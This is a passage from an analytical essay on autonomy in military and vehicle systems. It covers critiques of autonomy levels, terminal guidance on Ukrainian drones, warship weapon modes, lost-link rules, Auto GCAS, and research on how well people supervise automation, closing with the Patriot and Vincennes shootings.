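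A price index weights bread and rent by what households spend on each, but autonomy has no comparable source of weights. An evaluator could choose the weights that best predicted accidents, and the total might be very useful, but it would estimate accident risk rather than autonomy.

### The Defense Science Board's advice

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by a Defense Science Board task force of independent advisers to the Pentagon, recommended that the Pentagon stop using levels of autonomy. The task force had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of these levels and found them of little help to designers.

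The task force objected that a vehicle does not have a single level of autonomy, because it performs many functions at once and a person may control some while the computer handles others. This division also changes during a mission. The task force also thought that levels directed attention to the computer, when results depend on how well the computer and its operator work together. Military programmes had used the levels as development plans, with the next level as the goal, and the task force blamed this for designs that coped badly with unexpected conditions.

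Under one proposed replacement for a single scale, designers examine a system from three viewpoints. The first is the *cognitive echelon*, meaning the position in the chain of command of the person whose work the machine affects. A vehicle operator, a team leader and a mission commander make different decisions, and a computer could take over some of each person's work. The second is the mission timeline. A drone might take off by itself, need close direction over the target and then fly home alone. The third is a set of five trade-offs.

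| What designers have to balance | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Best performance in expected conditions against resilience in unexpected ones | The system becomes brittle |
| Efficient planning against thorough planning | The system keeps following a plan that no longer fits |
| Central control against distributed control | Coordination becomes expensive |
| A local view against a wide one | People receive too much data and decide more slowly |
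| Short-term goals against long-term ones | Cooperation between people and machines breaks down |

The Predator, a remotely piloted US aircraft, shows why the Defense Science Board wanted to look beyond the vehicle, since an autonomy level for the aircraft would not have reflected how its data were handled. The additional data it collected increased the number of analysts needed to sort through them by 30 per cent, yet only 5 per cent of the data reached soldiers on foot.

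The framework is a set of design questions, so it cannot replace levels for every purpose. A buyer could not use it to rank two drones, and a legislator could not use it to decide which weapons a ban should cover. The task force accepted that autonomy comes in degrees, calling it "a continuum" from complete human control to high-level supervision, but objected to dividing it into discrete levels and assigning one to a whole vehicle. The proposal reached the people who plan the Pentagon's research, and Bornstein (2015), in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, presented it to a defence-industry conference as part of the background to the department's work on autonomy.

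### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

Prompted by the Board's report, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues argued in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (2013) that the word "autonomy" combines at least two properties. *Self-sufficiency* is the ability to manage without help, and *self-directedness* is freedom from outside control. These properties roughly match the earlier distinction between capability and permission.

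NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than their operators let them do. A large team of engineers directed them closely because a mistake would have been so costly. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance, and they call it over-trust when people give a machine more freedom than it can handle. A single scale that combined capability and freedom could give an under-used machine and an over-trusted one the same middling score, even though the first needs more freedom and the second needs less.

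They also list seven objections to levels. The most relevant to measurement is that levels "aren't consistently ordinal", meaning that it is not always clear which of two actions belongs higher on the scale. Another is that autonomy depends on context, since a household thermostat that runs well by itself in a house might fail outdoors in an Antarctic winter. They also object that levels treat different kinds of work, such as carrying out a task and coordinating with a team, as equivalent, and that levels encourage people to think of simultaneous activities as a sequence. The other three are that levels do not meet the challenges of teamwork, are not centred on the people who use the machine, and give designers too little guidance.

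Several of these objections are to levels as a design tool, and a scale that fails to guide designers could still measure something. The objections about order and context are more serious for measurement, and the partial-order argument supports the one about order. The article adds less independent support for the Board's conclusions than it may appear to, because it draws heavily on the Board's report, which cites earlier work by David Woods, who wrote the article with three others.

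### Why people keep using simple scales

Regulators, buyers and users often need to know only which of a few arrangements they are dealing with. A driver has to know whether to watch the road, and one number would answer that question faster than a profile with a dozen scores. The roboticlab.eu teaching page *Autonomy levels* says one reason for having levels is that different regulations might apply to each. Popular Science's *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think* similarly argues that the loop terms used by Scharre and Horowitz let defence planners, lawmakers and human rights groups treat categories of weapons differently, and pay particular attention to those with a human out of the loop.

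Detailed frameworks also take a lot of work to apply. In the 2007 version of ALFUS, the scales for some measures were still "to be defined". Contractors from Future Combat Systems, a US Army programme that planned a large family of robots, took part in the workshops and had access to all three axes. For levels of autonomy, however, they proposed a single list of five: remote control, teleoperation, human directed, human aided and autonomous.

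A single scale can also be mathematically sound. Pairs become unrankable when one machine is ahead on one item and behind on another. This cannot happen if each level keeps everything the machine did at the level below and adds something. The SAE levels for cars come close to this. The profiles below use 1 for yes and 0 for no:

| Level | System steers and controls speed | System watches the road | System provides the fallback | System works wherever a person could drive |
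|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each row contains all the 1s of the row above, so any two rows can be ranked, whatever the weights. The sequence has a practical basis, because a car that did not watch the road could hardly recognise when it needed to make a safe stop. But the ranking relies on a crude measure of where the system works. If the size of the domain counted as a score, a level 4 shuttle limited to one route and a level 3 car that worked on every motorway in a country could no longer be ranked against each other.

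The three loop positions form a similar sequence for the single decision to attack, with less human control at each step. Scharre and Horowitz reject the search for a unified set of levels, but they use this three-step scale as their first dimension of autonomy.

### Where levels still work

Levels of autonomy work well for describing one function at one moment. According to the Defense Science Board, Thomas Sheridan's levels were a vocabulary for how a person and a machine were interacting at a given time during a mission. An engineer could use them to record that a munition navigates by itself but needs approval to attack, and would have no reason to average the two levels.

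A level can also serve as the threshold in a rule. A law that required a person to approve every attack would need a clear test of approval, but it would not need to rank mines against drones or measure how far apart the levels are. It would have to name the function being approved, because "human in the loop" could otherwise mean someone who approves only the flight path. Buyers can compare products by level if the scale is cumulative and covers one activity, but they would need separate information on how well each product works and in what conditions.

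Levels are much less useful for scoring a machine overall or comparing industries. They also predict performance poorly, although roboticlab.eu gives prediction as another reason for grading autonomous systems. A high level of human independence shows that a machine works without help, but the washing machine can do so because its job is easy. Levels have the worst record in development plans that treat each higher level as progress, at least according to the Defense Science Board. Those plans left gaps in what the machines could do, which the armed forces had to fill with extra staff.

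## How control passes between person and machine during a task

Many systems change their level of autonomy partway through a task. The pilot of a small attack drone may steer it for most of the flight and then let software control the final dive. In some systems, the designers fix in advance which part of the task software always controls. In others, an operator picks a mode. An event such as a lost radio link can also trigger the transfer, and a few machines take control when the person is about to run out of time to act. One drone may use several of these mechanisms in a single flight.

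### The last stretch of a drone attack

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft whose pilot sees through its camera and often crashes it into the target. The pilot needs a radio link until impact, but the link is often worst near the target. Russian units surround valuable equipment with portable jammers that block signals within 200 to 300 metres, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews. Hills and buildings can also block the signal. *Terminal guidance* avoids both problems by having software on the drone fly the last stretch.

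CSIS describes the steps for the VGI-9, a widely used targeting system. The pilot enters a PIN before the mission, flies the drone to the area and looks for a target on the video feed. After confirming one, the pilot locks on, and the software steers the dive towards the selected point without further input. If the link holds, the pilot can still nudge the drone towards, for example, the thinnest armour on a tank. With a $50 to $100 module from another Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, the pilot flips a switch and a red square appears around the target. One algorithm then tracks the target while another flies the drone.

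The pilot decides when the drone begins its final dive, and the software may then steer within limits its designers set in advance. It is supposed to stay on the object the pilot marked, which keeps the drone semi-autonomous under US policy even if nobody can send it commands during the dive.

A pilot can take back control of a drone as long as the link between them works. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a test in which a pilot locked an unarmed drone on to a moving car, lifted his hands from the controller, and took over again just before the drone reached the windscreen. In combat near the village of Borysivka, another pilot released a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, to attack a building. Russian jammers had already stopped two manually flown drones there. The Bumblebee lost its signal on the way down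 but still hit the building. The crew could not have called off the attack after the signal was lost, even if they had seen a civilian.

The main danger is that the lock shifts to another object. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) describes footage of a Russian Lancet-3 munition that locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last minute and struck a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer quoted in the same study called the technology "raw" in May 2025 and said drones had trouble following moving targets. The drone in the New York Times test followed a car for half an hour, but in daylight, over open fields and with no other traffic.

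Claims about hit rates are hard to check. CSIS reports that drones with autonomous navigation hit their targets 70 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for drones without it, and concludes that the technology makes strikes three to four times more likely to succeed. These figures come from statements by Ukrainian officers and companies, some of which sell the technology. The improvement also depends on the pilot. CSIS reports that highly skilled pilots hit their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time under manual control, so for them the figures imply that autonomous navigation raises the hit rate by a factor of 1.4 to 2.7.

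Early results for The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module were more mixed. All of the first ten test launches hit, Velhan writes in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, citing Le Monde, but a pilot in another brigade said that only about half of the first 20 combat strikes succeeded. With so few strikes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent. Smith (2026) reports in *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone* that by April 2026 the module's maker and a partner were claiming that a drone fitted with it was two to four times more effective. Defence Matters notes that no one has independently verified the headline figures for TFL-1 or published its false-lock rate. That rate would arguably be more useful here than the hit rate, because it would show how often the drone attacks something nobody chose.

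It is also unclear how common terminal guidance is. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, says it was standard practice across Ukraine's FPV fleet by October 2025, but The New York Times found in December 2025 that drones under full human control were still far more abundant. One supplier, NORDA Dynamics, had delivered over 50,000 modules by the end of 2025, a small number compared with the nearly two million drones that CSIS estimates Ukraine produced in 2024.

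### Modes on warships

Before an attack begins, warship crews can choose how much the computer will do, and they can change the setting later. The Phalanx gun has three modes, according to the defence news site The War Zone. In manual mode, the computer still identifies the threat and recommends firing, but the operator fires the gun. In semi-automatic mode, the gun needs approval to fire. In automatic mode, the computer runs the whole engagement itself.

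Aegis, a larger US system, connects a ship's radar, computers and missiles. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as an automated system designed to work "from detection to kill", with a radar that can track more than 100 targets. Operators can control it through *doctrine statements*, rules that specify automatic actions for targets that meet certain conditions. For example, a crew might write a rule for fast, low contacts approaching from one direction and leave every other contact to human decision. Aegis can therefore be more autonomous towards one kind of target than towards another at the same time. The crew chooses these automatic actions before any particular target appears.

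In both systems a person's command triggers the transfer, and another command reverses it. The transfer can go wrong because the crew has chosen a mode that doesn't suit the situation, as happened on two ships:

- In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark. Its Phalanx was in standby, and the crew did not activate it before the missiles struck, according to Military Machine. Thirty-seven sailors died.
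- During the 1991 Gulf War, the frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx in automatic mode when the nearby battleship USS Missouri launched a cloud of radar-reflecting chaff to confuse an incoming missile. The Jarrett's gun fired, and some of its rounds hit the Missouri, The War Zone reports. Nobody was hurt.

Automatic mode might have saved the Stark, and manual mode would probably have spared the Missouri, but manual control can also lead to accidents. In 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down a US A-6 aircraft that was towing a practice target. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* reports that people first blamed a mechanical failure in the Phalanx. According to National Security Journal, a review board found that the gun had been in manual control and that the gunnery officer had ordered it to fire too early.

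### When the radio link fails

The designers or crew of an uncrewed aircraft must choose beforehand what it will do if it loses its radio link. A camera drone often flies back to its launch point or lands. Attack drones need a different rule, because an enemy could otherwise turn them all back by jamming them.

The VGI-9 has a modest version of such a rule. The pilot's screen shows signal strength and the level of interference. If jamming starts, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it is past the jammed area and the pilot can resume control. The pilot has to point the drone the right way first, because this mode does not choose the course.

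In Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) attacked Russian bomber bases with FPV drones that trucks had carried nearby. The SBU said it used 117 drones. The drones used ArduPilot, software that can fly a drone between preset points and exchange data with distant pilots over a mobile phone network. Janes judges in *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) that the pilots probably took manual control near their targets. The SBU's head, Vasyl Maliuk, said that each operator had been given a specific aircraft to attack, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN. The SBU said that when some of the drones lost their signal, they used artificial intelligence to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads went off on contact with a designated target.

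Accounts differ on what the AI did. Just Security says each drone could identify and prioritise targets with its onboard vision. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) cites reports that the planners used old Russian planes in museums as training data so that the drones would hit weak spots. The think tank CEPA thinks machine vision may have guided the final approach but says there is no direct evidence. The SBU's description could also fit a drone that followed preset points to a parked bomber and exploded on contact.

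The reported damage does not show how well the lost-link behaviour worked. The Security Service of Ukraine claims in *June 1, 2025* that 41 aircraft were destroyed. Janes compared videos with satellite images and counted 12 destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged. Neither count separates the drones that pilots flew to the end from those that completed the attack on their own.

If Maliuk's account is right, a person chose which aircraft to attack in Spiderweb. A lost-link rule that lets the drone look for its own target leaves much more for the software to decide. Ukraine's Hornet drones can identify and track targets by themselves after being launched towards an area, according to Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*. A Janes analyst quoted there says that AI directs them on to military targets "as they find them",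 over 100 miles away. This is hard to reconcile with DroneXL's report that Ukraine leaves the choice of deep-strike targets to people because the drones spend hours over civilian areas. Practice may differ between units or may have changed.

An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that an error during a 200-kilometre flight without an operator could make a drone a danger to civilians or its own side. The operator may be able to correct the error if the link comes back, but otherwise the drone will keep following whatever rule it has.

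### A fighter that pulls itself up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control from a pilot on board the aircraft. The US Air Force began using it on the F-16 fighter in late 2014. Fighter pilots sometimes black out under high g-forces, lose their sense of which way is up, or concentrate so hard on a target that they forget the ground. Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers.

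The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a collision, it waits until the last instant, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot can override it but doesn't have to do anything for it to work. In one case, a trainee passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre and his F-16 headed for the ground. Auto GCAS began to pull up, and the trainee regained consciousness and pulled harder himself.

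The system waits so long because earlier ones had annoyed pilots. The F-16 already had six manual warning systems, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports, but they often sounded too early, and pilots ignored them or switched them off. They also could not help an unconscious pilot. The accident rate per flight hour had not changed. The developers concluded that a successful system had to be able to take control and be "nuisance free".

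These aims conflict because a larger safety margin above the ground allows for errors in the map or the prediction but also makes the system more likely to interrupt a pilot who is flying low on purpose. After tests in 2010, engineers adjusted the height margins and path predictions to protect pilots in more situations with fewer nuisance activations, according to DefenceTalk. They also gave disoriented pilots a way to start the recovery themselves.

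Auto GCAS's record looks very good. The tests included 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, in an undated count that seems to be several years old. Cases like the trainee's are convincing because an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed. But Lockheed Martin gives no count of nuisance activations in service, when the system interrupts a pilot who is in no danger. The Air Force Research Laboratory points out that Auto GCAS also relies on GPS and a terrain database. A wrong position or an outdated map could presumably make it pull up needlessly or too late.

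### Adjustable autonomy

*Adjustable autonomy* means that the division of work between person and machine can change while the system is running. Engineers have to decide who may change it, whether the machine may start or block a change, and how to signal the active mode to both.

| System | Can the machine start the change? | Can a person reverse it? | How does the person know the mode? |
|---|---|---|---|
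| Terminal guidance | No, the pilot locks on | Yes, on some systems, while the link works | A banner or coloured square on the screen |
| Phalanx | No, the crew sets the mode | Yes | The crew's own setting |
| Drone with an automatic lost-link rule | Yes, when the signal stops | Only if the link returns | Often only by noticing that the signal has gone |
| Auto GCAS | Yes, though the pilot can start it too | Yes, by overriding it | The aircraft rolls and pulls up |

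A machine can also request a change and leave the decision to a person. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sneak Peek* describes a demonstration by the drone maker Anduril in which an engineer directed four combat drones with a few spoken words. At one point the software requested authorisation and waited for his answer.

A system can block a transfer of control with a simple lock, as the VGI-9 does by keeping its targeting function locked until someone enters the PIN. The choice is harder when a person wants control back. The designers of Auto GCAS let the pilot override an automatic recovery, which protects against a faulty map but also lets a confused pilot cancel a recovery he needs. Without an override, the pilot could not stop a recovery triggered by a faulty map.

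Displays can make the mode obvious. In the New York Times test, the word "ENGAGE" appeared in a red banner when the software took over. TFL-1 uses green for manual control, red for AI targeting and blue for a mode meant for armoured vehicles. These signals help only while the operator is receiving video, and even then a person may need time to take over. At Borysivka the crew had lost contact with the Bumblebee and learned the result from another drone's camera. The drone may also be unable to distinguish a pilot who has deliberately let go of the controls from one whose commands aren't getting through.

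The operator may also need to know which software is in control. In February 2026 Anduril's YFQ-44A, an uncrewed fighter it is developing for the US Air Force, used two companies' autonomy software on one flight. According to a company announcement in ASDNews, *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril & Shield AI* (2026), the aircraft flew itself to a set point, where Shield AI's program, Hivemind, became active. Janes reports that Anduril calls the test flights "semi-autonomous" and says the operator is on the loop but not in it. "Semi-autonomous" here describes how the aircraft flies, not who selects its targets.

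### One drone in several categories

Changing a mode can also change a weapon's legal or policy category. Anduril's Altius drones are a good example. In a 2023 US Army exercise, Anduril's Lattice software controlled several drones at once. After one detected signals of interest, Lattice sent two Altius-600s, a scout and a loitering munition, to search for more signals and gather precise targeting data, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Anduril Demonstrates Lattice for Mission Autonomy at US Army EDGE23 Exercise* (2023).

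One setting could determine whether Lattice must wait for an operator's approval after it finds a target. If it must, the Altius is semi-autonomous under US policy, provided that approving a target counts as selecting it. Without that requirement, the same hardware would be an autonomous weapon, even if an operator supervised it. The Phalanx similarly changes category when its crew switches it from manual to automatic.

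Just Security attributes the approval requirement on the Altius to both system design and standard operating procedure. It relies on an interview with Anduril's chief executive, so the public evidence does not show how much of the restriction is in the software. A software lock would stop a crew from attacking without approval, whereas a procedure works only if the crew follows it. Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Evolves From Military Platforms To Missions* reports that in some of the newest military projects, only policy requires a person's explicit approval for lethal force.

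An inspector who took an Altius apart might therefore be unable to tell which category it belonged to, apart from the separate question of whether capability or actual use should decide. The inspector would need to see the software settings and the crew's orders, and a commander could change the orders during a battle. Jamming gives commanders a reason to change the orders, because a drone that needs a person's approval to attack cannot do so once it loses contact with that person.

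## How well people supervise and take over

Semi-autonomous weapons and partly automated cars both depend on a person to notice the machine's mistakes and correct them in time. The driver of a level 2 car has to see the stalled lorry that the software missed, and an operator approving a munition's target has to recognise that the "tank" on the screen is a tractor. Psychologists have studied how well people do this since about 1980, mostly in simulators. They have found that supervision tends to fail in one of three ways. People who only watch a process lose track of it, people accept a machine's output without checking it, and even an alert supervisor may have too little time to act.

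### Watching instead of doing

When automation fails, the people watching it often struggle to take over by hand. Researchers call this the *out-of-the-loop performance problem*. Endsley and Kiris studied it in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), using a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human experts, helped make decisions. After the expert system failed, slow decisions went together with low *situation awareness*, a person's grasp of what is happening now and what it implies for the task. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept.

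Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive thinking. Someone planning a route has to work out where they are and which roads lead on, but can watch a computer plan it without doing either. This suggested automating only part of the job, so that the person still had enough to do. A later experiment by Endsley and David Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), studied such intermediate levels in a different control task. In that task, people tended to be more aware with more automation, and also reported a heavier workload.

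In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) defend a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies that most of them had worked on. It is the best-known attempt to combine such experiments. Its main result was that more automation helps while it works but does more harm when it fails, which they call the *lumberjack effect* because taller trees fall harder. Within each study, the researchers counted a condition as more automated if the computer did more of one of four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting) or took over a later one.

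Few of the original studies reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each study and calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's tau. Tau is +1 if the score rises with every increase in automation, −1 if it falls with every increase, and 0 if there is no overall trend.

| Outcome | Studies with data | Average tau | Effect of more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
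| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | Better |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 | Worse |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Worse |
| Workload, as rated by operators | 12 | −0.24 | Lower, but the evidence is weak |

Performance fell much more after a failure when automation chose actions as well as analysing information. In studies that compared the two kinds of automation, tau for performance after a failure was −0.90, but only six studies made the comparison, and fewer still measured how people coped with a failure. A munition that finds a tank and proposes an attack is choosing an action in this sense, but the Harop is not, because its operator interprets the video and picks the target.

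These figures also don't measure the size of the effects. A study in which people reacted half a second late counts the same as one in which they crashed, provided both differences were statistically significant. Fourteen of the 18 studies used students as participants. The researchers did not find a safe middle level of automation, because each increase seemed to add some risk. Where recovery from failure matters, they recommended that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

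*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control with two degrees of automation in a weapons task. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target, and the pilot controlled weapon release. People made more tracking errors under manual control than under either degree of automation, and they responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. The study recommends leaving weapon release to the pilot, based on performance alone. The faster responses are a good sign, but they don't show that a pilot would notice if the computer identified the wrong target.

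### The dispute over trained operators

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, questioned whether results from simple laboratory tasks apply to professionals. They had expert operators do realistic work in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. A computerised procedure system guided the crews through tests of the plant's pressure relief system, in a manual version and three increasingly automated ones. More automation did not make crews worse at handling a fault, and it improved their situation awareness on the experimenters' measure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

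In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning explained why they expected this. They think that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that nobody can reliably deduce how people will perform in a control room from how they perform on a simplified task. On this view, designers should study the complex setting directly and base their principles on what they find.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the software itself gives a wrong instruction, misses a critical state or suddenly stops. In the experiment, a plant valve failed to close but the procedure software kept working. Software that helps crews manage faults might well improve their response to a stuck valve.

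They also objected to measuring awareness by asking operators how important various plant readings were, since an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not test the benefit side of the trade-off, and with eight crews in each ordering of the conditions, it may have been too small to detect a drawback. Contrary to the study's finding, the operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased, which is consistent with the model.

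The first objection seems to me the strongest for weapons, where the supervisor's main job is to catch the program's labelling mistakes. Yet a supervisor also has to notice civilians walking into the target area while the software works as designed, which is closer to what the plant operators faced. The study gives some reason to think that automation can help with this. Wickens and colleagues, who have their own model to defend, accept that how well it applies to real workplaces is an open question. Later contributions to the dispute have concentrated on what should count as an automation failure.

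### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It can cause an error of commission, when someone follows a wrong recommendation, or an error of omission, when someone fails to act because no alarm sounded. *Complacency* is the related habit of checking less and less because the machine is nearly always right. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject a more reliable machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement.

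Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people defer to AI in a military task. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Participants used a set of identifying features to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly or wholly obscured aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, a "team member", described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then gave a recommendation, and the participant could change their answer. The researchers varied whether this adviser was well tested and whether the recommendation was right.

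People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, the rate rose from 20 per cent among those with the least knowledge and experience of AI to a peak of 25 per cent, then fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion to AI among novices, over-reliance among people who know a little, and better judgement among people who know a lot.

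That interpretation goes somewhat beyond the data. Changing an answer is a mistake only if the new answer is wrong, and the curve combines good and bad changes. In the practice rounds, participants got an average of 2.65 out of 5 right, barely better than guessing. Someone that unsure of their own answer has good reason to listen to an adviser described in the survey as extensively tested. The fall at the upper end also depends on relatively few people, since three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1.

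In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) separated good advice from bad and used people closer to the military. In May 2025, they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice themselves.

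| Measure | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. They were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser was well tested as when it was still in testing, while the civilians responded about equally to both. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but say that they cannot prove it. The cadets answered three years after the civilians, by which time chatbots had become common, and they were better at recognising the aircraft.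 The adjusted estimate accounts for practice scores and AI background, but other differences between the groups could still affect it.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are probably too high. The 702 civilians each had five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, which gives about 1,560 trials. The analysis includes 1,592, so it seems to cover nearly every easy round with AI advice, including those in which the advice matched the person's first answer. People who were already right and kept their answer after receiving correct advice would therefore be counted as rejecting it. The same problem would, if anything, make the cadets' advantage on wrong advice look smaller than it is, because they started with the right answer more often and so had more chances to abandon it.

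Rejecting correct output still matters, because it can make a supervised machine worse than an unsupervised one. Suppose a machine classifies contacts as friendly or hostile and is wrong 1 per cent of the time. Its supervisor corrects 80 per cent of the errors but also overrules 2 per cent of the correct answers. The combined error rate is:

(0.01 × 0.2) + (0.99 × 0.02) = 0.0218, or about 2.2 per cent

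The supervisor catches most of the machine's mistakes but overrules so many correct answers that the total number of errors more than doubles. To reduce the total, they would have to overrule fewer than about 0.8 per cent of the correct answers, which gets harder as the machine becomes more accurate. A commander might accept more errors overall to avoid shooting at friends, since wrongly firing a missile and withholding a shot don't do equal harm. Still, the calculation shows that telling operators to be more sceptical is not automatically safe.

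High accuracy may also weaken the supervisor's checking. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A consistently accurate system may still be the safer choice overall, but if this finding holds, the supervisor would add little to its safety.

### How quickly people can take control

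The best data on take-over time come from cars. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies that had a total of 4,556 participants. They defined take-over time as the interval between a warning or a visible hazard and the driver's first intervention, such as braking, steering or pressing a button. It averaged 2.72 seconds across all the experimental conditions, but the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 120 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 90 metres in 2.72 seconds.

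The meta-analysis compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment:

| Comparison | Average change in take-over time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert | +1.19 seconds |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 seconds |
| Second take-over instead of the first | −1.00 second |
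| Warning by sound or vibration instead of by sight alone | −1.41 seconds |

The figures for closed eyes and for types of warning come from five or fewer studies each. Drivers with longer time budgets take over more slowly because they use the extra time to check their mirrors or adjust their position. A quick take-over is therefore often a sign of an emergency, and some studies found that hurried drivers braked or steered dangerously hard.

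Drivers probably perform worse than these averages suggest. A few very slow responses cause most of the danger, and the averages leave out drivers who never responded. Only five of the studies used real cars. According to one earlier review, less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and according to another, 10 seconds seems adequate. But Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to set a safe limit.

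It is also uncertain how closely drivers watch the road when they are supposed to. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the earlier findings as mixed. Some studies found that drivers glanced away from the road markedly more when partial automation was on. Some found a poor level of mental workload, while others found about the same level as in manual driving.

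A person supervising a weapon probably needs longer to take over than a driver does. Take-over time ends when the driver first brakes or steers, and braking is often reasonable even before the driver understands the problem. A weapons operator has to identify the object before acting, because stopping every uncertain engagement may let a real missile through.

### The Patriot and Vincennes shootings

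In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. In April, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its system for distinguishing friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles.

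The Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the battery's crew believed they were under attack. The battery received no valid electronic reply from the aircraft to show that it was friendly. It also lacked its normal communications equipment, so the crew did not have a full picture of the other aircraft in the area. They had about a minute to decide. The British inquiry found that they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

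A person therefore decided to fire on the Tornado, but had little to go on except the output of the system that had misclassified it. Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, which began with an error in an automated aid and continued because established practice favoured the automated settings. Automation bias only partly fits that description, because a crew with no other source of information may accept a wrong classification without being careless.

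The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite error in July 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own wrong judgement. The ship's data showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the crew expected an attack.

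Operators who doubted the machine more might have saved the Tornado, but the Vincennes crew might have spared Flight 655 by trusting their system more. Manual control would not obviously have helped on the Vincennes, because people there had already replaced correct data with a false account. The crew had accurate information and some minutes to use it, but someone also needed to compare the reported descent with the displayed altitude and be able to interrupt.

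These accidents show how supervision can fail but not how often it does, because investigators examine the shootings that go wrong and there is no comparable record of mistaken attacks that crews stopped.

### What a supervisor needs

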